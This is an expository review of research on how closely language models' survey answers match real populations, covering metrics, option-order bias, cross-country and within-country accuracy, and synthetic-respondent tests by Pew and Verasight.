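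**Structure** measures whether the differences fall between the right cells. In a survey, young and old people might answer a question very differently while men and women answer it similarly. A model that reversed this pattern could still have the right amount of difference overall. So da Silva and colleagues list the distances between all pairs of cells, once for the survey and once for the model, and calculate the rank correlation $\rho$ between the lists. The structure score is $\rho$, or 0 if $\rho$ is negative.

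The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PFS = (S_{acc} \cdot S_{adapt} \cdot S_{struct})^{1/3}$$

With a geometric mean, a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. The model that always picks option 2 has an adaptability of 0, so its whole score is 0 despite its 0.767.

Da Silva and colleagues used World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, with up to 687 cells per question. They tested seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and an older Mistral model for reference. They had 164 combinations of model, question and method, including versions they had trained further on survey data and two ways of reading the answers. Median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure was about 0.06. Structure was the weakest part in 159 of the 164 combinations.

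In 157 combinations, giving every cell the survey's average answer was at least as accurate as using the model. The models were therefore accurate mostly because their answers lay near the middle of the population. Nine combinations that used recent models as released exaggerated the differences between cells, but $\rho$ exceeded 0.1 in only one of them, so most of the extra variation was between the wrong groups.

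Some of the shortfall in structure may be noise in the survey. Dividing respondents into hundreds of small cells blurs the real pattern of differences, so even a second sample of people would score below 1. The test also covers only four questions and five countries, with prompts in English. Still, when da Silva and colleagues tried other versions of their formulas, structure remained the weakest part in at least 156 combinations. Their adaptability results are less stable. For one question, adaptability scores from option probabilities and from written answers had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so a model may seem to compress differences with one method but not the other.

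The overall score can miss one serious error, because the distance between two cells has no direction. If a third group's answers are the average of those of groups G and H from the earlier example, a model that swaps G's and H's answers leaves every distance between groups unchanged. It therefore scores perfectly on adaptability and structure. Its accuracy is 0.867, and its overall score is 0.95. This hardly affects the findings of da Silva and colleagues, since their models scored so low on structure, but a future model could score well while attributing each group's opinions to its opponents.

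### Do the answers fit together as people's do?

All these measures cover one question at a time, but people's opinions on different questions are related. Knowing that someone wants religion to play a larger part in public life helps predict what they think about mothers of young children going out to work. The "algorithmic fidelity" that Argyle and colleagues hoped for in 2022 included these relationships.

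Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as people's. They used ten groups from the World Values Survey, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They calculated each group's mean answer to each question, then measured how strongly the means for every pair of questions rose and fell together across the groups. They did the same with a model's answers and compared the two sets of correlations. Two random halves of the real respondents agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999, while a small Microsoft model with persona prompts reached 0.158. Versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group reached only 0.090, although their answers to individual questions were closer to the human ones. A larger model might do better, but these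 results show that a model can match people well on single questions without reproducing the correlations between questions.

Libovický found something similar by treating each conversation with a model as one respondent. The Mistral model came closest to American answers, at 0.022, but its answers were correlated with one another far too rigidly. On his measure, its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American pattern, whereas the countries he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart.

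Correct correlations between group averages don't guarantee believable respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) prove this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* by randomly reassigning the answers to each question separately among the members of a group. Every group average stays the same, and so does the score that Williams and colleagues use, but the respondents now hold random combinations of views.

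Kumagae and Kaneko compare whole respondents instead. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and measure the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. For each real respondent, they find the nearest synthetic one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people whom the synthetic sample covers worst, and divide it by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbours:

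$$RCG = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{synthetic}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{human}}}$$

They call this ratio the respondent coverage gap. A value of 1 means that the synthetic sample covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on American respondents from two surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They also built three simple statistical baselines from the real answers. One draws each answer independently, using the real shares for that question. Another sorts people into two types and uses the shares for each type. The third, a Gaussian copula, reproduces both the shares for each question and the correlations between pairs of answers.

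| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Two types of respondent | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |

Every model did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores connections between answers. The comparison favours the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the people they were meant to cover, and a researcher without survey data couldn't build them. The researchers therefore also corrected the models' answers to match the real shares for each question. The models then beat independent draws, at 1.126 to 1.150 on the World Values Survey, but still trailed the other two baselines. Wrong shares on single questions therefore explain part of the gap, and the rest comes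 from how the models combine answers.

Stronger models helped a little. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws, but still worse than the other baselines. Generating more synthetic respondents improved results slowly, and three of the models still hadn't reached 1 with 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones.

To see how the models fail, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the reverse distance, from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real one. Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents close to typical people and left the rest uncovered, which resembles flattening. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models produced respondents whose combinations of answers were unlike any real person's. The people a model misses tend to have unusual combinations of views, such as dissenters within a group, although the coverage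 gap does not identify them.

### Do the answers reflect the question at all?

A more basic objection is that a model's answers may have little to do with the content of the questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option. All the models showed a substantial bias connected with the letter "A", and in small models this bias was often strong enough to determine the answer.

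To correct for this, they asked each question with the options in every order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. They illustrate the method with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. When "Yes" is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When "No" is option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling, "Yes" gets 88% in one order and 16% in the other, which averages to 52%, although most people answer "No".

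After this correction, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread whatever the question. Preference-tuned models varied more, but were also closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. After the correction, a program that always chose "A" without reading the question would also produce an even split, so such a split isn't a balanced opinion.

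This is a serious problem for comparing groups. Suppose one group splits 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10. A program that answers at random scores 1.0 with the first group and 0.6 with the second, though it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used entropy, which is highest when every option is equally popular, to measure how evenly each group's answers were spread. For any given model, the higher a group's entropy, the better the model seemed to represent it.

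The pattern held in the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues used. Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers in theirs. The ranking may therefore reflect how divided each group is rather than whose writing was in the training data.

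The census questions alone are an odd test, because a model has no sex or health insurance to report and nobody told it whom to answer for. The opinion survey results are harder to dismiss. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with other option orders and other prompts, and their findings held. Those checks answer the concern about option order but not the link with entropy, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found both before and after correcting for order. On Santurkar's questions, the only exceptions before the correction were Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, and they too followed the trend after it.

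Meister and colleagues also tested GPT-4. When they asked it to state percentages, its estimates were much closer to real groups' answers than an even split was. So the near-random answers seem to result in large part from reading option probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues present their study as a critique of that method, and it doesn't show that models lack information about groups.

With newer models and other methods, the effect of entropy can reverse. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but it helped less as human answers became more evenly divided, and eventually made the match worse. They used option probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, which may account for part of the difference. But *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human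 Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo matched fewer groups on questions where human answers were more evenly spread.

These findings are compatible, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will look closest to divided groups, while one that mostly picks a single option will look closest to groups that mostly agree on that option. In both cases the score depends partly on how divided the group is. The direct test, which plots closeness against each group's entropy, covers models up to GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the strength of this link in the newest models is unclear.

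Newer models are still sensitive to the wording and order of questions and answers, though to varying degrees. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that all nine models it tested changed their answers after alterations that don't affect people's answers. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found that answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions were inconsistent across eight prompts, although most of the answers to a question usually fell on the same option or its neighbours. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects on OpinionQA questions in every model it tested, though these were modest in Google's Gemma 12B. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, can still lean heavily towards "yes" or "no" regardless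 of the question.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, found that the order of the options had mostly small effects, except on GPT-5 mini, whose answers shifted by up to 23 percentage points. In 83% of the cases the study checked, a model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the options reversed. This consistency is reassuring about order effects, but a model that always gives the same answer can't reproduce the spread of answers in a divided population.

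Researchers can average over option orders, which *GYROval* (2026) calls the only workable remedy for commercial models that return just text. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of entropy, but researchers can check for it by calculating the same score for a program that answers at random and for one that always picks the most popular option. If either program's scores rank the groups in the same order as the model's scores do, the ranking is not evidence that the model learned more about some groups than others.

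## Which countries' opinions do models give?

Durmus and colleagues ran an early test of this question using GlobalOpinionQA, their set of 2,556 survey questions. They took 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and worked out how each country's respondents had answered. The Anthropic model they tested had been trained mainly on English text, and the people who rated its replies during preference tuning were mostly North American. Its developers had also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

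### Three ways of asking

Durmus and colleagues used a Jensen-Shannon score, averaged over the questions, to measure how similar the model's answers were to those of people in each country. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers became more similar to that country's. When that country was China or Russia, they became closer to its answers than to any other country's.

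The researchers then asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country. The model translated the questions, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. Changing the language did not bring the answers closer to the speakers' opinions. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians.

One question was whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests or the government should be able to prevent them from doing so. In Turkey, 57% of respondents chose prevention. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model also chose prevention, citing a history of unrest and deference to authority. When asked in Turkish, with no country named, it chose free speech and called it a fundamental human right. A Turkish speaker who asked the question this way would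 have got the answer that was less popular in Turkey.

### What the average scores hide

A model can have a high average score for a country and still be far from its people's answers on a particular question. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model put 1.35% of its probability on "a strong economy", which 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians had chosen. It was closest to Americans but still 40 points away, and it gave almost no weight to the view that two in five of them held.

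On the question about sex between unmarried adults, naming Russia made the model's error larger, even though it brought the model's answers closer to Russians' over the whole set of questions. With no country named, the model's figure for "morally unacceptable" was about 30 points below the true Russian figure. When the model answered as a Russian, its figure was about 43 points too high.

Russians were split, so no single answer could have represented them. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that pooling a country's respondents hides these differences, and say it is unclear what a model should do when people within a country disagree.

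### The same test on newer models

Newer models produce a similar ranking of countries. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models and had them state percentages. On the OpinionQA score, which runs from 0 to 1, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average across the 66 countries and regions in the survey, at 0.862. Shuffling the answer options hardly changed the pattern of scores.

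The World Values Survey is so widely used that models' training data probably includes its questions and published results, so a second survey is a valuable check. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, each question 20 times in English without naming a country, then compared each model's most common answer with every respondent's. On average, the models' answers agreed most with those of Swedes and least with those of Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is wider than the one between any two social groups in the study, such as the highest and lowest earners. The differences between countries were almost unchanged when the researchers reweighted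 the respondents to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics.

These two studies tested default answers. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead gave personas from 59 countries to nine older, freely downloadable models, from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5. Each persona had two attributes besides nationality, such as age and income. Most of the models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better-rated governments, and they did poorly on Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

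Jian and colleagues argue that the errors lean towards American opinion. On more than half of all the questions, the GLM-4-9B model's answers as Iraqis were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. One example is a question about trust in one's family. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis trust their families completely, but the model's figure was around 40% for both. This example is weak evidence of an American lean because 40% is too low for both countries. A model that spreads its answers widely will look closer to whichever population is more divided, which on this question was the Americans.

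Another of their examples is more convincing. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. When prompted in English to answer as Jordanians, Qwen2.5-72B chose freedom 100% of the time. The model always gave the American majority's answer, so spreading answers too widely can't explain the result.

### Naming the country and changing the language

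Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B the same question in Arabic, and it assigned 79.2% to security. This contradicts Durmus and colleagues' finding that translation doesn't help, and later studies disagree on whether it does.

Liu and colleagues found the most consistent benefit from asking questions in a country's own language. They used the survey's own translations and ten countries where everyone had answered in one language, including China, Germany, Brazil and Vietnam. Matching the language brought models' answers closer to the country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to pretend to be Chinese had nearly the same effect (0.836), and doing both raised the score to 0.859. These results conflict with those of Durmus and colleagues partly because Durmus and colleagues tested whether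 questions in Russian made the answers *most* similar to Russians', whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether the answers became any closer.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting models in a country's language without naming the country brought their answers almost no closer to those of real respondents. The study used 101 World Values Survey questions, seven languages and 13 countries. The baseline was each model's answer in English with no country named, and the table shows how much closer each change to the prompt brought that answer to the respondents'. Positive numbers mean the answers came closer, from a starting distance of between 0.31 and 0.37. All the prompts in the table were in the country's language, and only those in the first column didn't name the country.

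| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction about someone else worked at least as well as a persona prompt with every model, and much better with GPT-5.4, but it removed only about a fifth of the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the real ones. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because Wedgwood and colleagues took one answer per question under each condition, and one answer can't match a divided public. They compared answers to the language-only prompt with those of everyone interviewed in that language, so Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans were grouped together.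 That may help explain why they found less benefit than Liu and colleagues did.

Naming the country helped most with Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and very little with Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's predictions for those last three were further from the real answers than its default predictions. The gains were also largest on religion, where these countries differ greatly and in well-known ways. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict, and GPT-5.4, for instance, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The models seem to capture the broad contrasts between countries better than the details.

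The effect of language also varies between models. In the study by Jian and colleagues, prompts in the local language usually improved accuracy, but they made the Llama 3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries and the smallest Qwen model less accurate for Spanish-speaking ones. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, and that a gap between two languages on one topic could narrow or reverse on another. Someone who wants a model to answer for Jordanians would therefore do better to name Jordan than to rely on Arabic alone.

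### Models built outside the West

The evidence so far suggests that models do not best match opinion in their developers' home country. The opinions of R1, a Chinese model, were not especially close to China's, and its ranking of countries resembled GPT-4's. Wightman and colleagues found similar patterns among models from American, Chinese and European companies. In a narrower test of three small models from the United States, Poland and China, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) found that none did best on its home country. The pairing of the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, with Chinese personas had the worst result of any model and country in the study.

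Some developers have set out to build models for a particular population. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones. For their opinion test, they chose 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and calculated which country each model leaned towards:

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

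$\text{Sim}$ is the same Jensen-Shannon score that Durmus and colleagues used. Dividing by the distance between the two countries makes the tilt range from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). If the countries score 0.5 with each other, and a model scores 0.4 with India and 0.6 with the United States, the model's tilt is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.5 = −0.4.

No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had a tilt of −0.22, further towards the United States than the French model its developers started from. Half of the Indian models leaned significantly towards the United States before the division, and the others were close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues count zero as a failure for a model designed for Indians. A score near zero is also hard to interpret, because a small model could get one if its option probabilities barely respond to the question.

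In India, 53% of respondents said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern the country, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Like the Anthropic model's answers on democracy, its answers matched the American majority's but varied far less than Americans' answers do. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian changed their tilt by only 0.02 on average, and asking in Hindi changed it by 0.06.

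Wedgwood and colleagues also tested models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers. None of them predicted its home population's answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. For Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, GPT-5.4's predictions moved 0.114 closer to the real answers, while predictions from Jais, the Arabic model, moved 0.022 further away. But all three regional models are small, so their results may be due as much to size as to culture. Nobody has run this test on a regional model as large as the leading general ones.

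### Singapore and Chile

Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 personas based on 2,012 real people in Singapore, then compared the personas' answers with those people's answers to 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the personas disagreed with one another less than the real people did. Their opinions also clustered in ways that bore little resemblance to the pattern among real Singaporeans.

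Lam and colleagues found only one earlier study of this kind devoted to Singaporean opinion. In it, Tan and colleagues reported that models did best with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse with Malays aged 35 to 44. Singapore has a large Chinese majority, so a national figure could look accurate even if the figures for Malays were badly wrong.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested whether models could predict the survey answers of 1,482 people interviewed face to face in Chile in 2024. The models were given each respondent's region, age, sex, education, class and occupation, and in some versions their political views. The match was best for people aged 45 to 59 and varied greatly between questions. Models scored above 0.9 out of 1 on some questions about trust in institutions, both on the share of answers they got right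 and on the F1-score, which also penalises missing the less common answers. They did much worse when asked about the state of the economy.

Wedgwood and colleagues, by contrast, found trust in institutions among the hardest topics. The Chilean study had models predict individuals' answers from detailed profiles, while Wedgwood and colleagues gave models only the country. Predicting trust well within one country is little evidence that a model can predict how trust differs between countries. The Chilean study tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since surpassed.

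### Is the country the right unit?

"Swedish opinion" may be too crude a category to compare with a model, because people within a country disagree so much. Social scientists are divided about this. Wightman and colleagues cite research finding that values vary much more within countries than between them, and other research defending nations as powerful cultural units.

The researchers used each respondent's country and 15 social characteristics, including age, income, education and religion, to predict how closely the respondent agreed with each model. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was about as much as the 15 characteristics together, or more. Country and characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%. Nationality therefore matters, but most of the variation remains unexplained even when these characteristics are included.

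The choice of questions matters too. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much someone is like a person who values tradition, the country explained much less for most of the models. Questions about current issues may partly reflect a country's politics and media. A model could therefore be "closer to Swedes" on climate policy and gay rights but not on what people want from life.

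### Countries without a good survey

All these comparisons depend on survey data, and the latest round of the World Values Survey covers only about a third of the world's countries. Jian and colleagues had to narrow the data further to compare countries on the same questions. Only 161 of the 257 multiple-choice questions had been asked in all 59 of their countries. None of the 161 was about science and technology, and only one was about corruption, so they dropped both topics. Wightman and colleagues say their analysis needs repeating with regional surveys such as the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro.

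Poverty, war and censorship make polling difficult and also limit what people publish online, so models may well do worse on countries without surveys than on Egypt or Myanmar. This is a guess, and nobody can check it without asking people in the unsurveyed countries.

Comparing models with survey answers has limits too. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Alemán and Woods, which warned that the World Values Survey's value scales don't measure the same thing everywhere and are comparable mainly among rich democracies. If Egyptians and Swedes understand a question differently, part of the gap between a model's answers and Egyptians' answers comes from the questionnaire. The interviews also date from 2017 to 2022, some during the Covid-19 pandemic, and opinions may have changed since. These problems weaken comparisons between distant countries more than those within Europe, where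 the European Social Survey has a better record of measuring the same values across countries.

### Does being closer to a country mean favouring it?

A model's answers can be closest to one country's opinions without the model being biased towards that country. Suppose 20% of people support a policy in country A, 50% in country B and 65% in country C. A model that answers with the average, 45%, is 5 points from B, 20 from C and 25 from A. It gives all three countries equal weight, and is closest to B only because B's opinion lies near the middle.

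Liu and colleagues tested for this by pooling the human answers into one average distribution and comparing how close R1 and the average each were to every country. R1 and the average were about equally close to the United States. R1 was closer than the average to some developed countries and further from most others, especially developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Chile had come second in the plain ranking, but the average was closer to Chile than R1 was. This suggests that Chile ranked high because Chilean opinion is close to the average, rather than because R1 was especially close to it.

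Matching a country's opinions less closely than the average across countries does isn't proof of bias either. That average is a good compromise, so a model that was merely inaccurate would do worse than it almost everywhere. But inaccuracy alone doesn't explain well why R1 matched a group of developed countries better than the average did. That result is better evidence than the ranking that R1 leans toward some countries' opinions, though it depends on how the average is weighted. Weighting countries equally gives Uruguay as much influence as India, while weighting them by population would let the largest countries dominate the average.

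Liu and colleagues suggest that R1 expresses an averaged view across countries rather than any one country's. Libovický describes a similar finding by Sukiennik and colleagues, who compared ten models with 20 countries and found that the models took a moderate middle position and matched the United States best. These findings seem to conflict with Sarvam-M putting 98% on one answer about military rule. Differences in method probably explain some of this. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which makes a model more likely to spread its answer across options, whereas Agarwal and colleagues read the probabilities of a tuned model, which are often concentrated on one option. A person who asks a chatbot for its opinion usually gets a single answer and doesn't see any spread across options.

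## Which groups within a country are answered for least accurately?

A model can match a country's overall opinion and still misrepresent the views of many people in it. Most research on groups within a country concerns the United States, where large, regular surveys break down answers by party, race, income, religion and age.

### The sixty groups in OpinionQA

In an influential early comparison, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) put their Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still cite the results as evidence that models favour some groups over others.

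When the prompt named no group, no model represented the general public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Preference tuning changed which groups' opinions the models matched most closely. OpenAI's base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while its tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and high-earning Americans. The table gives OpinionQA scores, where 1 is a perfect match, for a base model and the most heavily tuned model in the study.

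| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched every one of these groups less well than the base model did. Its match with liberals and high earners fell the least, and only in that sense did it "shift towards" them. On most questions it put over 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that on contentious topics its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within each group. Tuning does not always produce this shift, since AI21's tuned model kept much the same ranking of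 groups as the base models.

All nine models poorly matched the answers of some groups, including Mormons, widowed people, people over 65 and people who often attend religious services. How the groups rank may partly reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later argued.

Naming the group in the prompt helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups, and all but one of the models gave answers somewhat closer to those of the group they were imitating. But the improvement was usually about the same for every group, so the models still answered less accurately for the same groups as before.

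### Worse than giving every group the same answer

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave persona prompts to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Overall, these newer models were still less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

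The models' answers for groups were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This can happen even when a model correctly places a group above or below the average. Suppose 50% of all respondents support a policy, but only 42% of those without a degree do. The survey average is 8 points off for that group. A model that answers 30% correctly places the group below the average but is 12 points off.

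The comparison shows that an organisation with a national poll could have estimated these groups' opinions more accurately by copying the national figure than by using the models' answers. This doesn't mean that a town council with no survey would do better by guessing.

Ratto found that the models understated differences between groups on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, the models erased differences that the surveys had recorded. A health department might run a survey to find out who has trouble getting care, and a synthetic survey that gave every group the same answer would hide the problem.

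Other studies have found the same weakness with different methods. The survey average also did at least as well as the models in nearly all of da Silva and colleagues' tests. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' predictions about individuals with a simple lookup that predicted each answer from a person's demographics. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. The best of the four models, a version of Claude Sonnet, tied with it, and a small Llama model was right 49.6% of the time. On the World Values Survey, all four models were 14 to 22 percentage points behind the lookup when they gave a single answer.

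One reason may be that the demographic identity in a prompt has little effect on a model's answers. When *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire identity, the answers moved by less than 2% of the size of the model's error, and not reliably towards the new group's real answers. Racial identity had the weakest effect, and its effect depended most on the wording of the prompt. These results give some reason to doubt the common premise, described in *Necessary for What?* (2026), that a fuller demographic profile makes a synthetic respondent more faithful.

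### What models do know about groups

A model can give poor answers for a group and still contain useful information about how that group differs from everyone else. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested a way to extract it. The researcher asks the model what share of the group and what share of the whole population would choose an answer, subtracts the second figure from the first, and adds the result to the real national figure. If the model estimates 60% for the group and 70% for everyone, and a poll finds 55% for everyone, the estimate for the group is 45%. The model's estimate for the whole population was 15 points too high, and the subtraction removes that error if it affected the group equally.

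The study measures accuracy as the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do as well. In a set of new polls broken down by party, using the national result as the estimate for each party was worth 11 interviews. That is low accuracy, because a random sample of 11 people from an evenly divided group typically misses the true share by about 15 points. When the three smallest open models were shown the national result, their estimates were worth only 3 to 9 interviews, less than the national result itself. Two larger open models reached 14 and 20. With GPT and Claude models, the subtraction method was worth between 14 and 65 interviews when the model answered the two questions separately, and more when it answered them together.

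These results are compatible with Ratto's. A model whose answers are too high or too low for everyone will be less accurate than the survey average, even if it has the gap between groups roughly right. But the new polls in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compared parties, and the differences between Democrats and Republicans are large and widely discussed. A model that has learned them may be much less accurate about how unemployed people differ from people with jobs. On the General Social Survey, the national result alone was as informative as 36 interviews, which leaves less room for a model to improve on it. Those surveys also predate the models, so some of the models' accuracy there may come from memorised results.

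Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for models by comparing them on subjective tasks with human annotators, the people researchers pay to label text. Under conditions they consider common, models predicted a group's overall judgement better than the annotators did, including annotators who belonged to the group. But one member's impression of what the group thinks is a much weaker standard than a survey of the group. A model could estimate Mormon opinion better than most individual Mormons and still be less accurate than an estimate based on a poll's national average.

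### Black Americans and Republicans

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the questions in OpinionQA, published a test of "digital twins", which are synthetic respondents built from profiles of people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with high-quality polls and found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026).

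In a separate test that FlowingData describes, the polling firm Verasight and the analyst G. Elliott Morris found an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups. The error on disapproval of Donald Trump was as large as 15 points for Black respondents, and an error for one smaller group reached 30 points. Pew and Verasight both depend on interviewing real people for their income or reputation, so neither is a neutral judge of a method that might replace those interviews. But their finding about Black Americans agrees with Ratto's result for racial minorities and with the weak effect of race in *Readable, Faithful, Used*.

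Some of the measured error for small groups comes from the surveys themselves. If a poll includes 100 members of a group that is evenly divided, its figure for that group can easily be 10 points too high or too low. With 2,000 members, the margin is about 2 points. A model that predicts both groups equally well would therefore appear less accurate for the smaller one unless the researchers corrected for sampling error. Large American surveys include enough Black adults that sampling error is unlikely to explain a 15-point error, but it could explain much of the difference in accuracy between one very small group and another.

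The evidence on political parties is less consistent. When Verasight tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. The error was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, the opposite of what Pew's emphasis on Republicans would suggest.

The overall figure was more accurate than the figure for any party because opposite errors cancelled out. Verasight found that the system's estimates for every group were too close to an even split. If two parties are the same size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other support a policy, a model that estimates 76% and 22% is off by 14 and 12 points. But its average of 49% is only 1 point below the true 50%, so a client who checked only the national result would miss the errors within each party.

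Pulling answers towards an even split reduces accuracy most for groups whose members largely agree, while making answers nearly universal reduces it most for groups whose members are divided. Pew and Verasight could therefore disagree about which party is represented less accurately because their twins made different kinds of error, because they asked about different issues, or both.

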